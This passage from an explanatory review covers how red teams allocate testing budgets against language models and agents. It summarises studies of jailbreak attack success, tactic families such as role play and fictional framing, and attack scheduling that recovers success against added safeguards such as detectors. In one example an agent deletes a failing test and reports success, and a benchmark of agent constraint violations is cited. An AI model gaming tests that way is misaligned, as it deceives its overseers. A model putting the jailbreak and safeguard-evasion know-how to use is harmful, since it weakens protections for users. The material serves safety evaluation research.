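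Each scenario had a fixed severity score of 5 if the task involved an irreversible action, 4 if it involved a change with a payment or confirmation, 3 for any other change, and 1 if the agent only had to look something up. The predictor was a simple statistical model that estimated a scenario's failure rate from 17 features of its description, such as the number of passengers. It began with no data, and the method refitted it after every trial.

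The comparison used 824 recorded trials, between 6 and 17 per scenario. Each time an allocation rule chose a scenario, the result came from one of that scenario's recorded trials, and each rule could use a trial only once per run. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury repeated this 30 times with the recordings in different orders. They compared each rule's severity-weighted total of failures with the total from picking trials with every result known in advance.

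| Allocation rule | Weighted failures, 50 trials | Share of perfect foresight, 50 trials | 300 trials | 700 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 62.2 | 24.9% | 37.0% | 81.2% |
| Observed failure rate | 166.2 | 66.5% | 70.4% | 99.9% |
| Severity × observed failure rate | 205.3 | 82.1% | 82.5% | 99.9% |
| Thompson sampling with severity | 204.5 | 81.8% | 90.3% | 99.7% |
| Thompson sampling with severity and features | 215.4 | 86.1% | 90.1% | 99.7% |

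At 50 trials, the full method found 3.5 times as much as the even split. Most of the gain came from feedback and severity scores. A simple rule, which mostly repeated whatever had failed most often, reached 66.5 percent, and multiplying by severity raised this to 82.1 percent. Thompson sampling did no better than the simple rule at 50 trials but was clearly ahead at 300.

The scenario features, which serve as a defect predictor here, added 4.3 percentage points at 50 trials, or about two extra failures of the highest severity. They added 2 points at 100 trials and nothing measurable beyond that, because by then the rule had results from the scenarios themselves. The predictor had very little data to learn from, though, so the experiment doesn't show what one trained on an earlier campaign could add.

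The advantage over an even split shrinks at larger budgets partly because the comparison replays old trials. Once a rule has used up a scenario's recordings, it has to move to another scenario, and with 700 of the 824 trials, any sensible rule will find most of the recorded failures. In live testing, the same rule could use all 700 trials on a single scenario that always fails.

Two features of the data make the result hard to carry over to red-teaming. The agent failed about 42 percent of all trials, so 50 trials gave the rules plenty of failures to learn from. At a failure rate of 1 percent, 50 trials would often have produced none. Some recorded failures may also be faults in the test. Fifty of the scenarios came unchanged from a public benchmark, and according to Princeton University's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of them have known problems such as wrong answer keys. An agent will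 nearly always fail a scenario with a wrong answer key, so a rule that targets failures will keep selecting it.

### More failures, or the same ones again?

The experiment counted every failure, including repeat failures of the same scenario. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury don't report how many distinct scenarios failed, and they acknowledge that finding more failures doesn't necessarily mean finding more varied ones. Their figures for spending and failures per dollar imply that the even split found about 22 failures in 50 trials and the full method about 44. So the 3.5-fold gain combines twice as many failures with an average severity about 1.7 times as high.

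The even split ran 50 different scenarios once each, so its 22 failures came from 22 scenarios. The full method's 44 failures could have come from as few as three scenarios. If it recorded more than two failures per failing scenario on average, it found fewer failing scenarios than the even split. That seems likely, because 87 percent of its trials failed, while the scenarios that ever failed did so in only about two thirds of their trials. It probably kept returning to a small group that almost always failed. The marginal-value rule would have limited each of those scenarios to a trial or two.

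One remedy is to limit how much repeats can count. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, describe a goal of this kind for a program that searches for a model's factual and reasoning errors. If the program has found nₖ failures of kind k, the total value of its findings is the sum, over all kinds, of

min(nₖ, m)

where m is the largest number of failures of one kind that can count. With m = 2, 44 failures of three kinds would be worth 6, and 22 failures of 22 kinds would be worth 22. A few repeats still have some value as evidence that a failure is not a fluke.

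The program sorts failures into kinds only after the search, so it can't work towards this goal directly. Instead, it divides its tests between new topics and variations on earlier questions, and adjusts the division as results come in. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it used 36 percent of its tests on new topics when it started from one benchmark and 76 percent when it started from two others.

Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, most clearly measure the difference between finding more failures and finding more distinct ones. They started with about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,300 attack tactics collected from the internet, which make around 670 million possible request-tactic pairs. An attacker model turns each chosen pair into a prompt, and a classifier judges the target's reply.

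Zymet and colleagues compared guided allocation with choosing pairs of requests and tactics at random. Before each guided attempt, a small neural network scores 500 random pairs using a form of Thompson sampling, and the attacker model gets the pair with the highest score. The network treats requests and tactics with similar meanings alike, so it can generalize to pairs that nobody has tried. The guided method can't reuse a pair that has already succeeded. They tested an exploratory setting and an aggressive one, which concentrates sooner on what has worked. Each run had 10,000 attempts.

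| Target | Successes: random | Successes: exploratory | Successes: aggressive | Distinct requests: random | Distinct requests: exploratory | Distinct requests: aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2,521 | 3,626 | 5,673 | 2,408 | 3,021 | 2,613 |
| Llama-3-70B | 876 | 1,552 | 4,500 | 864 | 1,321 | 1,052 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,830 | 2,465 | 5,579 | 1,763 | 2,240 | 1,900 |

Against Llama-3-70B, the aggressive setting had five times as many successes as random choice, but those successes covered only 22 percent more requests. On the other two targets, the aggressive setting covered about 8 percent more. The exploratory setting had far fewer successes than the aggressive one but covered 25 to 53 percent more requests than random choice. A team that wants to know which requests the model will answer would pick the wrong setting if it compared the two by attack success rate.

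The aggressive setting looks better if the team wants to know which tactics work. Against Llama-3-70B, it succeeded with 2,933 different tactics, compared with 876 for random choice. But many of these tactics are probably variations on the same idea. When Zymet and colleagues grouped the exploratory setting's successful tactics by meaning, they found nine families, such as fictional framing and role play. They don't report the same count for random choice, so it isn't clear whether guidance found any additional families.

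Severity did not affect which pairs were chosen. One success, in which the target agreed that exercise could replace therapy, counted as much as any other harmful answer. The aggressive setting's successes were more concentrated in medical and health topics. The target may really be weaker on these topics, or the classifier may label replies about them harmful too readily. A person would have to read the replies to find out.

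### Prediction without feedback

A red team could also rank its tests once and never update the ranking, which is closer to what Schwa and BADS do. In *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, an early study of guided red-teaming, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) compared a fixed ranking with an approach that uses feedback. They chose 20,000 prompts from each of several large pools and sent them to BlenderBot, a small, long-outdated chatbot. A classifier labeled each exchange as offensive or not.

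The fixed ranking ordered prompts by their own offensiveness, highest first. The feedback method used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a prompt's result from the results of similar prompts and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. The method favoured prompts that were likely to succeed and whose wording differed from earlier successes. A third method also gave the Gaussian process the prompts' offensiveness scores. The table lists the percentage of the 20,000 prompts that produced an offensive exchange.

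| Pool of prompts | Random | Fixed ranking | Feedback | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the Bloom model | 0.8 | 7.8 | 10.3 | 12.4 |
| Written by the OPT-66B model | 4.2 | 41.5 | 11.4 | 52.5 |
| ConvAI2 conversations | 1.1 | 4.8 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 2.8 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Bot Adversarial Dialogue | 25.2 | 57.2 | 50.2 | 57.5 |

The fixed ranking beat random choice in every pool and beat feedback alone in three of the five. Adding feedback to the ranking clearly helped only in the first two pools, which were much larger than the others. Judging by random choice's success rates, the combined method found roughly three quarters or more of all the failures in the three smaller pools, so better guidance couldn't have helped much there.

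The classifier scored the prompt and the reply together, so an offensive prompt could raise the score even if the reply was mild. This may explain part of the ranking's success. Lee and colleagues ran another comparison after removing all the offensive prompts from the Bloom pool. The advantage over random choice was smaller but still large. The ranking succeeded with 3.1 percent of prompts, the combined method with 6.4 percent, and random choice with 0.6 percent.

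No prompt appeared twice in these runs. In all five pools, the feedback method's successful prompts overlapped slightly less in wording than randomly found ones. The same was true of the combined method except in the OPT-66B pool, where its successful prompts overlapped more. Lee and colleagues didn't count how many kinds of failure the prompts exposed. They also tested a version that edits prompts by replacing words, which raised the success rate on the Bloom pool to 39 percent. That gain comes partly from improving the attacks, so it is weaker evidence about allocation.

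A predictor can also learn from attacks on one model and then guide attacks on another without further updates. Zymet and colleagues trained the aggressive version of their network on Mistral-7B and used it unchanged against Llama-3-70B. It succeeded in 25 percent of attempts, compared with 9 percent for random choice and 45 percent for a network trained on Llama-3-70B itself. In the opposite direction, the network trained on Llama-3-70B did almost as well against Mistral-7B as one trained on Mistral-7B (55.5 compared with 56.7 percent). A predictor trained on another model can therefore be very useful, but feedback from the target sometimes brings a similar further gain.

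### When the attacks improve

Guided allocation helps less when all the available attacks are good. *Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate prompt generator for each of ten attack styles, including slang, role play and historical scenarios. At each attempt, an allocation rule chooses a style based on what has worked against the target so far. One rule picks the most successful style nine times out of ten and a random one otherwise. Another, UCB (upper confidence bound), adds a bonus to each style's success rate, larger for styles with fewer attempts, and picks the style with the highest total.

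To isolate the effect of allocation, the team compared the first rule with choosing styles at random against Llama-3.1-8B, allowing one attempt per request. The rule raised the success rate from 38.5 to 50.9 percent when the generators had no special training, but only from 55.8 to 58.7 percent after the team trained them to write more effective attacks. On the test set of 104 requests, these gains amount to 13 and 3 more successful attacks. Training the generators helped more than choosing among them, much as EvoSuite's settings mattered more than the division of time.

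Each request counted once, so repeats couldn't inflate the result. But the judge only checked for a list of refusal phrases, so some of the successes may have been harmless replies. The paper's larger figures, such as at least one success in ten attempts for 93 percent of requests to GPT-4o, come from comparisons with entirely different attack methods, so they don't show how much of the advantage comes from allocation.

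In Ziakas and colleagues' results, the first rule and UCB used different styles most often against the same model, which gives some reason for caution about their suggestion that a rule's most frequent choices reveal a model's particular weaknesses. Against GPT-3.5-turbo, the first rule used uncommon dialects in 71 percent of attempts, while UCB used them in 10 percent and used historical scenarios most. Against GPT-4o, slang was the first rule's most used style but among UCB's least used. Several styles may work about equally well, and a rule that settles quickly would then favour whichever succeeded first. To diagnose a weakness, a team would do better to give every style the same number of attempts.

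### What the guidance costs

In the airline experiment, the full method found five times as many weighted failures per dollar as the even split. But the dollars cover only the simulated customer, not the cost of running the agent or the human work of writing the severity rules and scenario features. All the replays, for every rule and budget, took only about 15 minutes on one chip.

Zymet and colleagues report that guided and random runs took about the same time, but the guided runs used one extra chip for the network, in addition to the six or nine used for the other models. If that chip is counted in full, the aggressive setting covered slightly fewer distinct requests per chip-hour than random choice on two of the three targets. This is a harsh way to count, because a network with about 2,200 weights hardly needs its own chip. The exploratory setting does better than random choice whether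 or not the extra chip is counted.

Lee and colleagues limited the number of prompts sent to the target but not the number of calls to the classifier. To build their fixed ranking, they had to score every prompt in the pool, which took a million classifier calls to choose 20,000 prompts from the Bloom pool. Leaving classifier calls unlimited makes sense when the classifier is much cheaper to run than the target. Red-Bandit's main cost is training ten generators before the first attempt, but a team can spread that cost over many campaigns. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* orders attacks by historical success rates and, unusually, counts the scheduler's own costs together with those of the attacks.

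### Choosing between a cheap and a costly generator

Sometimes a team has to choose how to generate its attacks as well as where to aim them. A large model may write better attack prompts than a small one, but the same budget buys fewer of them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), written mostly by Anthropic researchers, addresses this choice by forecasting the most effective prompt each model would produce.

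The team can calculate the chance that a prompt will elicit a particular harmful answer by using the probabilities that the target model gives to each successive word, without sampling thousands of replies. The more prompts a generator writes, the higher the best one's chance is likely to be. If Q(n) is the level that one prompt in n exceeds, the forecast assumes that

−ln Q(n) = A / nᵈ

The team estimates A and d from the ten most effective prompts in a small trial and extends the curve to larger n. Suppose Q is 1 in 10^6 for n = 100 and 1 in 10^4 for n = 1,000. The exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, and under the formula it falls by a third again with each further tenfold increase in n. The forecast is therefore about 1 in 460 for n = 10,000 and 1 in 60 for n = 100,000.

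Jones and colleagues used these forecasts to choose either Claude 3.5 Haiku or Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the prompt generator. The budget covered 10,000 to 90,000 Haiku prompts, and each Sonnet prompt cost 10 to 100 times as much. The forecasts were based on 100 to 1,000 trial prompts from each model. Across 223 combinations of settings, the forecasts were right about which generator was better 63 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for always choosing the one that won more often. When the two generators' best prompts differed in effectiveness by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79 percent of the time.

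This is a modest gain, though a wrong choice finds only slightly fewer failures when the generators are nearly equal. The forecasts also tend to be too high, and the error grows the further they extend. A given budget buys many more Haiku prompts than Sonnet prompts, so Haiku's forecast always has to extend further, which probably biases the choice towards Haiku.

The experiment measured only the highest chance of a harmful answer, so it doesn't show which generator would find more distinct failures. It also left out the cost of the trial prompts. If a trial used 100 prompts from each model and a Sonnet prompt cost 10 times as much as a Haiku prompt, the trial would cost as much as 1,100 Haiku prompts, or between 1 and 11 percent of the budget. With 500 prompts from each and Sonnet at 100 times the price, it would cost slightly more than a whole budget of 50,000 Haiku prompts. A team could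 recover some of this cost, because trial prompts are also attacks and may expose failures. But it would need to set the size of the trial before knowing whether the choice of generator matters.

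## What happens when the model or its safeguards have changed?

Predictions based on past red-teaming results can go out of date whenever developers retrain a model or put a filter in front of it. Software defect predictors usually lose accuracy over months as a project changes, but a new safeguard can take only a day to change which attacks are most likely to succeed.

### How a good ranking went stale

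*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* is the closest test of this problem. It recorded how often each of 30 published attacks succeeded on 50 harmful requests, with no safeguards added to the target model. It then used these success rates to choose attacks for 100 new requests. Each request got at most five attempts, and testing stopped at the first success.

The simplest method tried the attacks in order of past success rate. Another had GPT-4o rank them for each request, using the past success rates along with descriptions of the attacks and the target. Thompson sampling started from the past rates, treating each as the result of five tests, and updated them after every request. A combined method adjusted GPT-4o's rankings using the current results.

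The researchers ran all four methods on GPT-5.2, first with no added safeguard and then with each of three safeguards. The first safeguard uses the model's reply to infer the request behind a disguised prompt. The second checks whether slightly altered copies of the prompt have the same effect. The third is a detector, a separate model that classifies inputs and outputs as safe or unsafe. GPT-5.2 and the historical success rates stayed the same throughout. The table gives the percentage of requests for which an attack succeeded within five attempts.

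| Added safeguard | Past success only | GPT-4o's ranking | Thompson sampling | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77 | 79 | 77.6 | 79.8 |
| Infers the hidden request | 62 | 67 | 62.2 | 67 |
| Tests altered copies | 51 | 54 | 54.8 | 55 |
| Detector | 19 | 28 | 25.4 | 34.6 |

With no added safeguard, the four methods did about equally well. With the detector, the historical ranking fell from 77 to 19 percent and the combined method from 79.8 to 34.6 percent. Most of the drop seems to come from the detector stopping attacks regardless of their order, but the combined method's better order recovered almost 16 points. With 100 requests, a gap that large is probably not due to chance, though a gap of a few points could be.

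The attack with the best record dropped out of the top ten once the detector was in place, and the one that had ranked seventh became the most effective. Testing in the order of the historical ranking, with only five attempts per request, never included the new best attack. The first three attempts succeeded on 19 percent of requests, and the fourth and fifth added no further successes.

An outdated first choice matters less if the next choices still work. With the safeguard that infers the hidden request, the historical ranking succeeded on 12 percent of requests at the first attempt, down from 36 percent, but on 50 percent within three attempts. GPT-4o's ranking succeeded on 31 percent at the first attempt. Its instructions didn't mention the safeguard, so it can't have anticipated the change. It probably did better because it matched attacks to requests, and because the researchers had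 told it to put different kinds of attack near the top. Including different kinds of attack in the top five therefore gives some protection if the ranking becomes outdated.

GPT-4o's rankings used about 11,800 tokens (pieces of text) per request, often more than the attacks themselves. With the detector in place, the combined method used about 65,000 tokens per successful request, including those for ranking, compared with 70,000 for the historical ranking and 45,500 for Thompson sampling. With no added safeguard, it used about four times as many tokens as the historical ranking. Roughly nine tenths of the ranking input was cached text, which providers usually charge less for, so the difference in cost would be smaller.

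Because testing stopped at the first success, the results show for how many requests at least one attack worked, but not how many attacks worked on each. Developers who blocked the successful attack wouldn't know whether another would also work. Stopping early also distorts the feedback by making the second attack look weaker than it would if the team had tried it on every request, since they tried it only on those that resisted the first.

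### Is a stale ranking worse than none?

The study doesn't show whether the stale historical ranking would do better or worse than a random order against the detector, because it tested random orders only without an added safeguard. In that condition, the historical ranking succeeded on 77 percent of requests on GPT-5.2, and a random order succeeded on 19 percent.

The random baseline looks unreliable. Against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another target, the random order succeeded on 15 percent of requests at the first attempt and 72 percent within three. If each request had received its own random order, every attempt would have had about the same 15 percent chance of success, and three attempts could have reached 45 percent at most. The researchers probably used one random order for all the requests, in which case the 19 percent for GPT-5.2 depends heavily on which five attacks came first. Thompson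 sampling is a steadier comparison. Without any history, it succeeded on 64 percent of requests to GPT-5.2, so the history added about 14 points for a method that also learns as it goes.

In theory, a stale record can be worse than none. Cheung and Lyu (2024), in *Leveraging (Biased) Information*, studied a tester who chooses repeatedly among several options, has old data on each, and wants as many successes as possible. Their baseline was UCB, a rule that ignores the old data and favours options with high success rates or few tests. They proved that, even with unlimited old data, any rule that clearly beats this baseline when the old data are accurate must do much worse than it in some cases where the data mislead. To save tests, the tester has to neglect options with poor records, and then has little chance of noticing that one of them has become the best.

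A tester can avoid this trade-off if they know a limit, V, on how far any success rate has moved. Cheung and Lyu's rule calculates two optimistic estimates of each option's success rate and uses the lower one. The first uses only new results. The second pools old and new results, then adds V times the old data's share of the pool. With 90 old tests, 10 new ones and a V of 0.1, the added amount is 0.09, so the old data can still be useful. With a V of 1, it is 0.9, and the rule effectively uses only the new results.

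Thompson sampling has no such protection. Cheung and Lyu cite earlier work showing that Thompson sampling with a wrong prior can do worse than good methods with no history. In a simulation in *Information-Directed Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a strongly biased starting record misled both Thompson sampling and a rule that always chose the option that looked best.

### How far do failures persist between versions?

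A red team can rarely set V low when the model itself is new. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), which supplied the 30 attacks in the scheduling study, ran them on ten models. The average success rate was 74.5 percent on GPT-4o and 29.5 percent on the later GPT-5.1. If every attack had weakened equally, the old ranking would still have been right. But one attack that succeeded on 86 percent of requests to GPT-4o never succeeded on GPT-5.1, while another succeeded on more than 90 percent for both. (The requests and judges were not identical.)

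The ranking of broad attack types also reversed. On GPT-4, attacks that adapt to the model's replies succeeded more often than attacks that try random variations (71.5 percent versus 45 percent). On GPT-5.1, the random variations succeeded more often (50.9 percent versus 26.8 percent).

The topics on which a model is weakest can also change from one model to the next. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* used two of its attack methods on all three Anthropic models. The attacks succeeded in 5.76 percent of attempts on Opus 4.8, 2.72 percent on Fable 5 and 8.19 percent on its successor, Fable 5.1. Attempts to get help with exploiting software flaws succeeded about 22 percent of the time on Opus 4.8 but never on either Fable model. Fable 5.1 was weakest on psychological manipulation, where 45.6 percent of attempts succeeded.

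The study's counts show roughly how well one model's weak categories predict the next model's. Across its ten harm categories, the rank correlation is about 0.24 between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 0.36 between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. In Bae's experiments with maths, code and proofs, allocation rules lost their advantage when the correlation fell to between 0.3 and 0.55. Ten categories are too few for a precise estimate, but allocating the budget by the previous model's ranking might have been little better than splitting it evenly. Child safety was the worst category for both Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, but only the eighth worst for Fable 5.1.

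The researchers used a different attacker model for Fable 5.1, which may explain part of its higher rate. But they used the same attacker model for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the pair with the lower correlation.

A newer model may be more or less safe than the one it replaces. *JailMeter* (2026) reports that 11 attack methods generally succeeded less often on newer Llama and GPT models. But *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), which compares older and newer models from nine product families on 40 agent scenarios, found that misconduct fell in five families and rose in four. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) tested four older models and their successors on the same 726 prompts. Attacks succeeded more often on the newer GPT and Claude models and less often on the newer Pixtral and Qwen models. The order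 of the four families stayed the same, with Claude the safest and Pixtral the most vulnerable. A ranking of developers by how vulnerable their models are may therefore stay accurate longer than the measured attack success rates.

Failures in ordinary use are somewhat more stable. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested the simulation that OpenAI uses to forecast failure rates from past ChatGPT conversations. For GPT-5.4, the paper compared the simulation's forecasts with the assumption that each of 20 kinds of failure would be as common as in the previous model. The simulation was closer for 11 of them but no better on average, so the old rates were a strong guide. Still, more than half of the rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more.

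The same study found that reusing a team's most successful prompts is a poor way to predict how failure rates will change. Across several releases, Williams and colleagues looked at failures whose rates had changed by at least that factor. Using prompts that had caused failures in earlier models, they could predict whether the rate would rise or fall only 54 percent of the time, about as well as a coin toss, while simulation with ordinary conversations was right 92 percent of the time. Retesting old failures shows whether developers have fixed those particular prompts, but it may reveal little about the behaviour as a whole.

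### Using the old system as a stand-in

An old version can still be useful if the team checks how closely the new one resembles it. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, developed a way to do this for self-driving cars and robots. They ran many tests on a cheap stand-in, such as a simulator, and a few on the real system. They trained a model on the real results to predict how badly the system would do in other scenarios, and used the stand-in to correct these predictions.

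For each new scenario, the method looks at similar ones. Suppose it has n scenarios with both a predicted real score y and a stand-in score s, and k more with only a stand-in score. Its estimate is

average of (y − βs) over the n scenarios + β × average of s over the k scenarios

The weight β depends on how closely the two scores move together. If they are unrelated, β is zero and the stand-in has no effect. With the best β, the correction multiplies the variance of the estimate by

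1 − ρ² × k / (k + n)

where ρ is the correlation between the scores. A correlation of 0.5 can remove up to 25 percent of the variance, but a correlation of 0.15 can remove only about 2 percent.

The experiments fit this pattern. In a task with real driving images and synthetic copies of them, the correlation was about 0.5, and using the stand-in raised the share of tests that found a failure from 17 to 24 percent. In a driving simulation where the correlation was about 0.15, 32 percent of tests found a failure with the stand-in and 35 percent without it, although the failures found with it were slightly more varied.

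Some failures had no counterpart in the stand-in. For example, a robot arm picked up a drinks can in one simulated scene but failed in a second version of the scene with extra visual noise. A competing method missed cases like this because it assumed failures would carry over. The equivalent mistake in red-teaming would be to test a new model only where the old one had failed.

These were not language models, but transfer tests by Zymet and colleagues showed that one language model can also stand in for another. At their exploratory setting, the network trained on Mistral-7B succeeded in 18.4 percent of attempts against Llama-3-70B, compared with 15.5 percent for a network trained on Llama-3-70B itself. The second figure is probably lower because it includes attempts made while the network was still learning.

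A red team can measure the correlation by running the same prompts on both models. About 100 prompts would usually be enough to tell a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.15, unless failures are very rare.

### Detecting a stale predictor early

The first step is to identify which earlier safety checks are out of date, which requires no new tests. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a work on robots, recommends recording which component versions each safety check covered and marking the check as stale when any of them changes. For a language model, the record should include the system prompt and filters as well as the model's name. Williams and colleagues found that failure rates often varied more during a single model's deployment than between one model and the next, possibly because of changes to system prompts and other settings.

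The record should also identify the judge, since a new judge can make a good ranking look outdated. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) compares three ways of grading the same eight attacks. The attack with the highest success rate under one procedure, 52.7 percent, scored 6.7 percent under another. A team that has changed its judge should regrade some old responses with the new one before attributing different results to a change in the target.

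Once testing begins, the quickest way to notice a change is to try the attack that ranks first on past results. In the scheduling study, that attack succeeded on 36 percent of requests before the researchers added a detector and 3 percent afterwards. At the old rate, ten failures in a row would happen only about 1 percent of the time, while at the new rate they would be the usual result. Ten attempts would therefore probably have been enough to show that something had changed.

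They wouldn't have shown that the order was wrong, because a safeguard that weakens every attack equally leaves the old order intact. The scheduling study measured the change with a statistic, ranging from 0 to 1, that compares how difficult the old and new requests were. It rose from 0.08 with no added safeguard to 0.63 with the detector. For samples of this size, chance alone would rarely produce a value above about 0.24. But this statistic also rises when all attacks weaken together, and calculating it took 3,000 attempts (all 30 attacks on all 100 requests), compared with at most 500 for the campaign it was meant to inform.

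To find out whether the ranking has changed, a team has to test some attacks that it expects to fail. It could choose a tenth of its attempts at random and compare their success rate with the guided attempts' rate. If the two are about equal, the lift has fallen to 1 and the predictor is no longer helping. In a campaign of 500 attempts, only 50 would be random. If 5 percent of those succeed, the team will see two or three successes, enough to detect a badly wrong ranking but not a slightly worse one.

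A team can also send the same requests to both versions and measure the share whose outcome changes. *RADE* (2026) suggests doing this with a fixed set of requests and a fresh one. Some outcomes will change by chance. If a model gives a harmful answer to a request half of the time, two runs of the same version will disagree half of the time. The team should therefore run the old version twice and check whether outcomes change more often between versions than between those two runs.

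There is no dependable way to predict which individual requests will newly fail. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examines ordinary questions that small open models answered correctly before an update and wrongly after it. The old model's low confidence did not fully account for the new errors. Comparing the two versions' probabilities often helped with harder maths and coding problems, but no signal was best for every update, and combining several rarely beat the best one. Most of these signals require access to the model's internals, which an outside red team usually doesn't have.

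## Can past failures lead to failures of a new kind?

A failure can be new in three senses. Suppose a red team has found and recorded that a model gives out private addresses when the request is part of a scene in a novel. If a differently worded scene also gets an address, that is a new instance of a known kind of failure. If the same framing works in Portuguese, or gets the model to write malware, the known kind has occurred in a new language or task. But if the model, working as a programming agent, deletes a test that its code can't pass and reports success, the team has found a kind of failure that isn't in its records.

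Predictors are good at finding new instances of known kinds of failure. In the hidden-failure study, ranking prompts by their similarity to prompts that had already failed found more than twice the average share of Qwen's hidden failures.

Past failures can also help find known kinds of failure in new places, if those places are similar enough to the old ones. Zymet and colleagues' network could score combinations of requests and tactics that nobody had tried. *DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this works unevenly. It tested simulated agents that park a car, keep a humanoid robot upright or drive round a track, using a predictor that had learned from each agent's training log. For the parking agent, the predictor's AUC was 0.82 on ordinary configurations and 0.81 when the car started from positions outside the logged range, but only 0.63 when the target was a parking slot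 that never appeared in the log.

A cell's score reflects only the kinds of failure already in the records. Signs that don't depend on the type of failure may still help a little in finding new kinds. Schwa gives recently changed code a high score regardless of the type of bug, and a red team could similarly run extra tests on a newly added tool.

A test that triggers a new kind of failure is wasted if the judge doesn't recognise the failure. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) gives an example from fuzzing, where a fuzzer can carry out an attack that gains forbidden privileges and record nothing unusual unless someone has written a check for that. Similarly, a judge that looks only for harmful text would pass the agent that deleted the test.

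### Why neglected cells keep looking safe

Red-teaming has a selective-label problem because a cell gets a label only when someone tests it. If the team stops testing a cell, no new failures appear in its record, and a predictor retrained on that record will keep scoring the cell as safe.

Tax authorities have the same problem. *VAT tax gap prediction* (2019) estimates how much income Italian firms fail to declare, but it had the undeclared amounts only for a small group of audited firms. The authorities had chosen these firms for reasons probably connected with how much the firms were hiding, so data on them alone can't give an estimate for the others. The selection criteria were also confidential, so there was no direct way to correct for them, whereas a red team knows its own selection rule.

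If two cells both fail 10 percent of the time, 50 tests in each might by chance record 6 failures in one and 4 in the other. If every new test then goes to the cell with more recorded failures, another 100 tests will bring the totals to about 16 and 4. The first cell will then appear four times as bad as the second, whose record can't change because it gets no more tests.

Dividing failures by tests removes most of this illusion, since the observed rates are then about 10.7 and 8 percent. But a rule that always tests the cell with the higher rate will still choose the first one. Repeated testing eventually corrects a rate that is too high, but a cell whose observed rate is too low may never get the tests needed to correct it.

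A gentler rule would divide new tests in proportion to recorded failures, so the first cell would get 60 percent of them. On average, its share stays at 60 percent however many tests the team runs, even though the cells are equally faulty. In any one campaign, the share drifts before it settles, with about a one in six chance of settling above 75 percent and a one in four chance of settling below 50 percent. If one cell fails slightly more often than the other, its share gradually approaches 100 percent.

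Mathematical models of predictive policing produce the same loop. If software sends police to where they have recorded the most crime, and they then record the crime they see on patrol, it can keep sending them back to the same neighbourhoods whatever the true crime rate. Residents' reports also come from places the police don't patrol, so they weaken the loop, but they don't remove it. A red team could use failures reported by users to weaken its own loop, but these wouldn't remove it either.

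One remedy is to give less weight to failures found in cells that were more likely to be picked. If the rule picks the first cell with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4, a failure in the first counts as 1/0.6, or about 1.7, and a failure in the second as 1/0.4, or 2.5. The two weighted records then grow at the same average rate, as they should. Weighting cannot correct the record of a cell that had no chance of being picked.

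### What random tax audits add

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, audits about 15,000 returns a year at random within income groups, so that ordinary taxpayers have some chance of selection. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) reports that these random audits reveal new areas of noncompliance, show how much tax goes unpaid overall, and train a risk model that the IRS uses to help pick returns for some of its other audits. The IRS doesn't train the model on the results of the audits that the model helped select.

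Henderson and colleagues tested other ways of choosing returns by replaying random audits from 2006 to 2014. Each method could select 600 returns a year from more than 10,000, and received the results a year later. It also had to estimate the average amount of unreported tax per return, including returns it hadn't selected. The table gives averages over 20 runs.

| How the returns were chosen | Tax recovered | Average error of the estimate | Audits that found almost nothing |
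|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 53.1% |
| Highest predicted amounts | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 36.5% |
| Highest predicted amounts, plus a 10% random share | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 38.3% |

The 10 percent random share cut the error by a factor of more than 2.5 and reduced revenue by about 5 percent. That loss may be due to chance, because the confidence intervals overlap.

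In the experiment, however, always choosing the returns with the highest predictions recovered the most tax, and there was no sign that random audits helped to recover more. All the methods began with two years of random audits, and Henderson and colleagues suggest that the highest-prediction method also explored by accident, because its predictions were noisy and the mix of returns changed every year. They warn that accidental exploration may not be enough with a larger population and budget. The results don't count new types of noncompliance, so they can't show how many the random audits would have revealed.

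They also designed a method that gave every return some chance of selection and riskier returns a higher chance. It recovered $41.5 million. Weighting each result by one over its chance of selection removed nearly all the average error, but individual estimates were often far off, with a standard deviation of 31 percent, compared with 15 percent for fully random selection.

### Testing as species discovery

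Random tests can also show how much remains to be found. Ecologists have worked on this question for decades because they can't catch every insect in a forest. In one survey, 102 researchers spent 66 person-years collecting 129,494 insects and other arthropods from about half a hectare of rainforest and found 6,144 species. They had to estimate from the sample how many species they had missed.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies the ecologists' methods to software testing. It treats each test as a captured animal and the behaviour the test triggers as the animal's species. For a red team, each kind of failure would be a species, and "no failure" would be another, very common one.

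Species that appear only once in the sample are the best clue to those that haven't appeared at all. If f₁ kinds of failure have appeared exactly once in n tests, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next test reveals a new kind is

f₁ / n

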